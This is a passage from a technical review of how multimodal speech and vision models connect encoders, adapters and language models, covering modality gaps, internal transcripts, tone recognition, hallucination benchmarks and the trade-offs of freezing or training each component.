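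Hsu and colleagues compared the vectors for the two versions layer by layer. They were similar in the middle layers, but the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong ones differed in the last six. Attention was also more spread out over speech. In the late layers, 90 percent of it typically covered 3.7 times as many tokens. Compressing the recording or merging its tokens corrected some of the speech-only errors, so sequence length is probably part of the problem.

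Making speech vectors more like text vectors doesn't always help. When Hsu and colleagues gave them the same average and spread as text vectors at the input, BBH accuracy fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent. *Understanding the Modality Gap* reports that more selective changes to the direction or length of speech vectors corrected both misunderstood words and factual errors, so the language model must already have contained those facts.

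Cuervo and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Let Q be the original text model and P the model after speech training, with t for a typed passage and s for the same passage containing speech. D measures how far apart two probability distributions for the next token are, and is zero if they match:

forgetting = D(Q(· | t), P(· | t))

misalignment = D(P(· | t), P(· | s))

If the language model stays frozen, P and Q are the same for typed text and forgetting is zero. Any remaining loss must come from misalignment, which depends on what the encoder and adapter pass to the language model.

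Cuervo and colleagues kept the encoder frozen but trained both the adapter and the language model. Across their models, misalignment accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in scores on spoken input, and forgetting explained little beyond that. When they trained the models to predict the next word on audiobooks and conversations, more data made misalignment worse on other subjects. Training the models to match the text model's full set of probabilities reduced misalignment, even with the same recordings.

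### Whether speech models only transcribe and then answer

A pipeline of speech recogniser and language model can answer spoken questions without an adapter. To find out whether speech models do anything different, Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, paired Whisper with the same language model that each speech model contains. He then measured how often the two systems gave the same answer to the same question, using Cohen's kappa:

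κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ultravox, an open speech model, agreed with its matched pipeline at a κ of 0.93 when sorting spoken news into four topics. κ corrects for chance agreement. If two systems agree on 95 percent of questions and would agree on 25 percent by chance, κ is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. When both systems were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. Most of these errors followed a correct transcription, so they came from the language model rather than from speech recognition. But a few keywords are enough to identify a news topic, and κ fell to 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on the sentiment of film reviews. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its matched pipeline, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85.

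Billa also looked for a transcript inside Ultravox with the logit lens. At layer 31, about a third of the decoded tokens were words from the recording. When he gave this rough text to a second copy of the language model, its answers matched Ultravox's almost perfectly on news topics (κ = 0.94), but poorly on sentiment (0.14) and common sense (0.25). Ultravox must therefore use information that the logit lens doesn't recover, such as words encoded in a different form.

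In his strongest test, Billa removed the directions in the vectors that predict text. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero on every task in both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, while removing as many random directions did much less damage. He concludes that the models need an internal transcript, but the scores are too low to be clear evidence of this. A model that had lost only the words could still guess the sentiment of a review correctly about half the time, so a score near zero suggests that it had stopped giving usable answers. Billa also kept removing these directions while the model was writing its answer, when it has to represent text whether or not it has transcribed anything.

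*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) supports the idea of an internal transcript using less drastic methods. In models trained on sequences that mix speech and text, the transcript and predictions of the next word can be read inside the model before it turns them back into speech. The effect is stronger in models that answer more spoken factual questions correctly.

Noisy recordings show differences between pipelines and speech models that clear recordings don't. With background voices as loud as the speaker, Billa's main Whisper pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 points, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and common sense. A speech model can still do better in individual cases. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", which led the pipeline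 to the wrong command. A speech model can often recover the meaning in such cases, perhaps because its vectors preserve several possible words. In another example, the same kind of model recognized a request for music but changed "rap" to "rock".

### Tone of voice

Audio provides a clear case of information passing through the adapter and then going unused. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad and whispered. They trained linear probes to identify the style at each stage and tested the probes on speakers not included in the training data. They also asked the models to describe the tone. Guessing among the seven styles would give 14.3 percent accuracy.

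| Stage | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Adapter output | 78.5 | 81.3 |
| Last layer of the language model | 78.7 | 73.6 |
| Written answer | 19.7 | 53.7 |

Qwen2-Audio recognised whispering in 1.2 percent of whispered recordings, although its last layer still distinguished the speaking styles well. Its answers followed the words instead, describing "Go to hell!" as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 93.9 percent of the whispers. Koduru and colleagues attribute this to its being trained to produce speech as well as text, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in their adapters and language models.

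Koduru and colleagues then tried to fix Qwen2-Audio by retraining only its adapter, a single matrix with about 5 million weights. The training rewarded adapter output that let one classifier identify the style and kept another from identifying the content. Afterwards, the model's answers depended slightly less on the words, but no more on the tone. They conclude that a linear adapter can't separate style from content. That goes too far, because their own linear probe could find the style in the adapter's output. Their training also never rewarded the language model for naming the right tone. Zhang and colleagues taught LLaVA-1.5 to name cars by training its adapter on the answers, and the same approach might work here.

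Other models also rely heavily on words. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on emotional readings of neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock". Five models named the emotion correctly 16.5 to 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.9 percent for always choosing the most common emotion. Adding a transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 34.0 to 19.8 percent, so the neutral words seem to have overridden the voice. In Billa's tests on emotions in television dialogue, a pipeline that received only the words scored 51.8 percent, while three open speech models scored between 30.2 and 43.6 percent.

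Speech models sometimes benefit from the sound. Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone on questions where stress, pauses or background audio can matter. Differences in answer format explain part of this gap.

These results do not rule out that a frozen language model can use tone. *Dual Information Speech Language Models for Emotional Conversations* (2025) reports that frozen models can use both words and tone when the adapter separates the two. *FreezeEmpath* (2026) places an emotion vector from the encoder after the speech vectors, between the embeddings of a few connecting words. During training, ordinary text containing the transcript and the name of the emotion guides the frozen language model. The adapter thus learns to deliver tone in a form close to words, which the language model can already process. *Freeze-Omni*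 (2024), which also uses a frozen language model, left emotion for later work because handling it would need a more general encoder.

### Sounds that aren't there and instructions that stop working

In *Understanding sounds, missing the questions* (2024), Kuan, Huang and Lee studied object hallucination in audio and found that models able to describe a recording well could still fail when asked whether it contained a particular sound. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes a test much like POPE. Models are asked whether the audio contains a given sound, such as a dog, and the absent sounds are chosen either at random or adversarially.

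Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of error. *HalluAudio* (2026) covers speech, environmental sounds and music, with thousands of human-checked questions on each. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 12,000 open-ended questions and found a hallucination rate of 36.5 percent even for Gemini 3.7 Flash. They count both claims that the recording doesn't support and false statements about related topics, such as the history of an instrument. The second kind can be an ordinary factual error, so this rate isn't comparable with the error rates from POPE or CHAIR. Four repair methods helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

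Questions about single sounds can't detect mistakes in the order of sounds. If a door slams and then a dog barks, a model that reverses the two will still correctly confirm that both occurred. An adapter that works on short windows keeps the order in its output, but the language model still has to use that information.

Any words a model produces from silence are invented, so silence would be the audio equivalent of a blank picture. The closest error measured here is the insertion of extra words in noisy speech. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* reports that adjusting the strength of the induction heads reduced these insertions with two of three language models. The adapter did not change, so at least some invented words depend on how the language model processes the speech vectors.

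Training on speech can also stop a model from following instructions. After SALMONN had trained mostly on transcription, descriptions of sounds and short answers, it often performed one of these tasks regardless of the request. It followed the instruction for only 29 percent of spoken factual questions, and never when asked to write a story about a recording. Tang and colleagues found that halving the strength of the LoRA matrices restored these abilities but reduced accuracy on the trained tasks. They then used the weakened model to write 12 stories and trained the full-strength model on them for 12 steps. That model followed the instruction for 98 percent of the questions and every story request, and its error rate on the audiobooks didn't change.

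The frozen weights had kept the ability, but the newly trained parts had suppressed it. The adapter may not be mainly responsible, because training only the LoRA matrices on the stories worked about as well. Still, the case resembles Lee and colleagues' image adapter, which stopped frozen Qwen3 models from writing out their reasoning. In both cases, training on narrow examples taught the new parts to produce a particular kind of answer as well as to pass on the input.

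### Image experiments still to try on sound

A spoken question includes the name of its subject, so it isn't a close match for a factual question about a picture. A recording of a nightingale with the question "Where does this bird spend the winter?" would be closer, because the model would have to recognise the song before it could recall the fact. Researchers could keep only the birds a model can identify from their song, then compare its answers about the recordings with its answers when given the typed name, as Cohen and colleagues did with pictures. The results above can't show whether late recognition prevents recall for sounds, as it may for images.

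These studies also leave open whether an audio adapter can learn a new distinction by itself. Lee and colleagues' training on 1,000 examples per visual skill would be easy to repeat with engine faults or bird calls, keeping the encoder and language model frozen. Training an adapter on invented facts, such as random birth years for 1,000 unfamiliar voices, would take a similar effort. Every speaker would have to say the same words, or the language model could learn the years from what people say instead of how they sound.

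## What changes when more than the adapter is trained

An adapter can't recover a detail that the encoder never captured, and it can influence the language model only through its input. Many of the remaining errors begin in those two frozen parts, so training them should remove some. To train the encoder, the program extends the chain rule one step further back. If φ stands for the encoder's parameters, the gradient is

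∂L/∂φ = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)(∂zₖ/∂V)(∂V/∂φ)

The factor ∂L/∂zₖ already trains the adapter. The other two factors describe how a visual token depends on the encoder's output V and how V depends on φ. Training can now change V, so it can also raise I(Y; V), the limit on what any adapter can pass on.

Developers mostly choose between four options:

| Trained parts | Example | Reason for the choice | Main cost |
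|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | GLM-5.2 with Lee and colleagues' adapter | Little computation, and no change to answers to typed questions | The encoder can't learn missing details |
| Adapter, then adapter and language model | LLaVA-1.5 | The language model learns to use visual tokens | Text abilities can suffer |
| Encoder and cross-attention layers | Llama 3.2 Vision | The encoder can adapt while text abilities stay intact | Billions of extra weights |
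| Most or all parts, in long joint training | Kimi K2.5 | Images and text shape the same weights | The most data and computation |

Training also becomes harder to manage as more parts are trained. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a roadmap for the field, notes that developers can use one learning rate (the size of each training step) for all the trained parts when the encoder is frozen. Once the encoder trains too, they need different rates for different parts. Mixing images in from the beginning also requires extra measures to keep training stable.

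### Moving useful features to the encoder's output

Meta's Perception Encoder is the clearest case of an encoder that improved by training through a language model. Bolya and colleagues first trained it much as OpenAI trained CLIP, then connected a language model to different layers of the encoder. The system averaged 56.6 on four tests of reading documents, charts and diagrams when the adapter was on the last of the encoder's 50 layers, and 65.9 when it was on layer 47.

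The encoder originally learned to produce one good vector for the whole image, so its last layers specialise in building that vector. Features that a language model could use are easier to access in slightly earlier layers. The size of this effect varies between encoders and tasks, and was much smaller in the two LLaVA-style systems tested in *Seeing Before Answering*.

To move the useful features to the output, Bolya and colleagues joined the encoder to a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained only the adapter on a million image-text pairs, then trained the encoder, adapter and language model together on 70 million examples of photographs, documents, charts and videos. Finally, they froze the encoder and connected it through a new adapter to a different language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

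| Test | Original encoder | After training through a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, charts and diagrams (average of four tests) | 60.8 | 72.4 |
| DocVQA, questions about documents | 65.4 | 84.4 |
| OK-VQA, questions that need outside knowledge | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Locating described objects | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 90.1 |

This comparison used the original encoder's best layer, so the gains don't come only from connecting the adapter to a better layer. After the training, the best layer was the last one. The system also got better at locating objects, although none of the 70 million examples involved that task. This suggests that the training made existing features easier to use. On documents, however, the new encoder did better than any layer of the old one, so it must also have learned something about reading. The improvement carried over to a language model from another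 family, Qwen2.5, whose average on the four reading tests rose from 64.8 to 72.9.

The effect on hallucination was smaller. The error rate on POPE fell from 11.6 to 9.9 percent, which removed about one error in seven. Xu and colleagues got a similar reduction by giving LLaVA-1.5 a SigLIP encoder. A better encoder evidently improves the reading of small print much more than it reduces the tendency to report absent objects that usually appear with those in the image.

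Bolya and colleagues also tested whether the language model needed training. In shorter runs that trained the encoder and the adapter, unfreezing the language model raised the overall average only from 78.1 to 78.4. Captions improved slightly, and answers to questions about images and videos got slightly worse. But when the encoder stays frozen, training the language model can matter a lot, as it did in Verma and colleagues' work on leaf diseases.

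### What happens to text abilities

If the language model's weights don't change, it answers text-only questions the same way as before. For Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta trained an image encoder and new cross-attention layers but left the weights of Llama 3.1 unchanged, so that developers could use the new model in place of Llama 3.1 without losing any text abilities. The language model accounts for 8 billion of the 11-billion-parameter version's weights, leaving roughly 3 billion for handling images, compared with 21 million in LLaVA-1.5's adapter.

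Freezing the language model also makes some errors easier to interpret. Llama 3.2 Vision lost 5 points in the factual-recall tests of Venhoff and colleagues, and forgetting can't explain the loss because the text weights are unchanged. LLaVA-MORE, which is built on the same text model but changes its weights, lost 18 points. This doesn't prove that freezing is better for recall, since Meta trained Llama 3.2 Vision on far more images and each system answered questions only about the pictures it had recognised.

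A controlled measurement of the damage comes from Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*. They trained small systems with a pretrained image encoder, and gave every run the same total amount of text and of captioned images. Only the order differed. Some runs mixed the two from the start, while others began with text alone and saw the captions in a more concentrated form later. These are the results for systems with a billion parameters:

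| Text-only steps first | Share of captions afterwards (%) | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag (%) | MME (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| 16,000 | 63 | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0 | 71.2 | 41.6 |
| 24,000 | 78 | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7 | 70.9 | 41.6 |
| 32,000 | 100 | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4 | 68.4 | 42.1 |

HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text from four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. When training ended with captions alone, the model lost most of its ability on this test. When the final data still included 22 percent text, the model scored only 3 points lower than when text and captions were mixed from the start, so keeping some text in the training data prevents most of the damage.

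Liew and colleagues fitted a formula to the extra text loss that builds up when captions enter the training data. For their 300-million-parameter system, it approaches

0.741 × 0.105R / (0.105R + 1 − R)

where R is the share of captions. At R = 0.5 this is about 0.07, and at R = 0.8 it is about 0.22. Web pages with their pictures left in place are gentler, with a value of about 0.08 at R = 0.8, probably because they resemble the text that the model already knows. The formula doesn't cover the collapse at R = 1. The size of this text penalty hardly changed in larger models, up to 3.5 billion parameters.

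### Joining late or training together

The same table shows little visual benefit from joining late. Caption loss was lowest when the captions came last, but lower caption loss didn't consistently bring higher scores on MME and GQA. The advantage in caption loss also shrank from 0.159 in the 300-million-parameter system to 0.095 in the larger one. Captions are short and formulaic, so a model can get better at predicting them without getting better at answering questions about images.

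The Meta study *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect of timing. Its models were trained on a trillion tokens, starting with between zero and 800 billion tokens of text alone, after which half of the data was visual. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the models did on general picture questions, reading and spatial tasks. The benefit to language levelled off between 600 and 800 billion text-only tokens.

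Much of this decline could come from training on less visual data. A model trained on images from the start received 500 billion tokens of visual data, while one given images only after 800 billion tokens received just 100 billion. Liew and colleagues held the amount of image data constant and found no clear reduction in visual performance from joining late. Their models were small and trained on only 56 billion tokens, though, so a reduction might still appear in longer training.

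Han and colleagues also trained every model on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data after a text-only phase of varying length. The image encoder was frozen, and the image-specific weights inside the language model started from random values. In models with more text training, those weights changed the vectors less, and attention from the words to the image was lower. They call this "vision laziness". The finding fits the language-prior account of hallucination, since an image improves a model's predictions less when the model already predicts text well. But the experiment measured activity inside the models, and lower attention doesn't always mean worse answers.

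Neither study tests whether the system needs a pretrained encoder. Shukor, Fini and colleagues at Apple trained 457 models from scratch for *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), some with a separate image encoder and some that took in image patches directly. The two designs reached nearly the same loss for the same amount of computation. After instruction training at 1.5 billion parameters, their average scores were 46.8 with the encoder and 47.6 without it. A separate encoder therefore doesn't hinder learning from images, at least when it is trained with the rest of the model.

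This comparison removes an advantage of LLaVA-style systems, whose parts have already been trained on other data. Shukor and colleagues measured how much it helps to start from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. A model trained from scratch caught up on captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents with pictures. Late joining therefore mostly saves the training needed to learn language again.

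The value of a pretrained image encoder also depends on scale. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two matched series of models with up to 44 billion parameters. One series had a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder, which was trained along with the language model, and the other received nearly raw image patches. Text loss was almost the same in both. At the largest compute budget tested, the series without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much computation to reach the same loss on multimodal data.

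That gap was narrowing, and Chen and colleagues predict that it will close at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what they estimate for Kimi K2.5. The prediction is an extrapolation beyond their measurements and an average over different kinds of material. The gap should close early for science questions and charts, but much later for reading text in images, using software interfaces and describing photographs.

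Their training curves also show that a pretrained encoder avoids a slow start. Without one, the loss fell slowly for a while and then dropped sharply. During the drop, attention to the image in one middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.22 to 0.65. The start is slow because the image positions are trained only through their effect on the words. At first they contain nothing useful, so the word positions make little use of them, and training improves them very little.

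### The same question as text and as a picture

One might expect joint training to make a model treat a typed word and a picture of that word alike. *VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 30 models the same 1,500 questions as typed text and as images of that text. Two-thirds of the questions also came with a separate picture.

| Model | Typed question (%) | Picture of the question (%) | Gap (points) |
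|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9 | 61.6 | 0.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 64.5 | 62.2 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 60.1 | 50.0 | 10.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.5 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |

NEO had the largest gap, and its score on pictures of questions was close to chance. It is a native model, meaning it has no separate pretrained image encoder. Its developers started from the text-only model Qwen3, added new layers for image patches, and trained the result on about 390 million image-text examples. NEO therefore had to learn to process images from relatively little data, after it had learned language.

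Xiaomi's MiMo-VL has the older design of an encoder, a projection layer and a language model, but its multimodal training covered 2.4 trillion tokens. The comparison with NEO rules out the idea that removing the encoder is enough to unite text and images. It doesn't show that the older design is better, because the two models also differ in their data and language models. Liu and colleagues attribute NEO's result to too little training on pictures of text, which is plausible, but they didn't retrain it to check.

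MiMo-VL's gap of 0.3 points is also less impressive than it looks. Reinforcement learning narrowed it only because it lowered the score on typed questions by 2.6 points and the score on questions shown as pictures by 0.6.

The two LLaVA-OneVision models are closer in design, and the gap fell from 25.5 points to 10.1 between versions. Reading seems to be the main difficulty. When Liu and colleagues had a separate text-recognition program transcribe the pictures for Qwen3-VL-8B, its score rose from 52.3 to 56.0 percent, more than halfway to the 59.1 percent it got on typed questions. For GLM-4.1V, a handwriting-style font widened the gap from 3.1 to 9.2 points. Better encoders and more pictures of text should help with both problems, whether or not training starts with images.

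### What developers freeze now

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (July 2026) reports that most vision-language models still connect a separately pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model through a light projection layer. The main change since LLaVA is that developers now often train the encoder along with the language model, which Chen and colleagues describe as common practice.

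"Native" usually refers to when images enter training, and many native models still have a pretrained encoder. Liew and colleagues cite Mistral Large 4 and the Kimi models as combining such an encoder with early mixing of images and text. Google's Gemma 3 kept its SigLIP encoder frozen, yet it recalled facts equally well from pictures and from names in Venhoff and colleagues' tests, so good recall doesn't require training the encoder further. It probably depends more on how much the language model learns from images.

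Developers of closed models publish few such details. Han and colleagues list Gemini among the models that learn from images early, but too little is public to make a similar comparison of which parts of the leading closed models stay frozen.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Newer models have improved only moderately on standard tests of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. Bolya and colleagues list POPE scores between 88.3 and 91.1 percent for five open models from 2024 and 2025, compared with about 84 percent for LLaVA-1.5. All five trained on much more data than LLaVA-1.5, and most have better encoders, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of joint training.

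A larger problem is that models often describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models questions about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models described details of the missing picture more than 60 percent of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the prompt included extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. When asked to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often reported serious conditions such as melanoma and heart attacks.

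When the images were removed from six benchmarks, four of these models also kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. The adapter-only GLM-5.2 system kept 74 percent of its MMMU-Pro score without images. The benchmarks differ, and some of the retained accuracy comes from guessing, but the similarity suggests that training more of the system hasn't made benchmark scores depend much more on the image. The tests are part of the problem. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it outscored the leading multimodal models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

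When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy dropped. The model evidently behaves differently when the question implies that there is a picture. This can happen because training examples nearly always include the right image, so training doesn't teach the model to check for one.

Blank and unrelated images cause similar errors. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, which answered without relevant visual evidence in 57.3 to 75.0 percent of cases. A separate detector used a frozen CLIP encoder to compare the question with the image, and cut the rate to 7.5 percent by withholding suspect answers. The mismatch can therefore usually be detected from an encoder's output, which suggests that the main problem is how the models answer.

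*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports that training can remove part of this behaviour. The training changed only small modules added to the language model, and it contrasted the right image for a question with wrong ones. Afterwards, the model no longer answered questions about blank images as if it could see something. It still made errors when given the wrong image of the right kind, such as a scan of another patient, and it sometimes declined to answer about a valid image.

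The models in these tests all have successors, so current rates may be lower. The results still show that long multimodal training doesn't guarantee that a model will detect a missing image.

Some errors also remain when a model reads an image perfectly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights and other properties, and asked for a selection that met several conditions. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 19.75 percent of its selections from eight cards were valid. When it received the same facts as text, 33.5 percent were valid. Better visual training might close that gap, but the model would still fail on about two-thirds of the problems.
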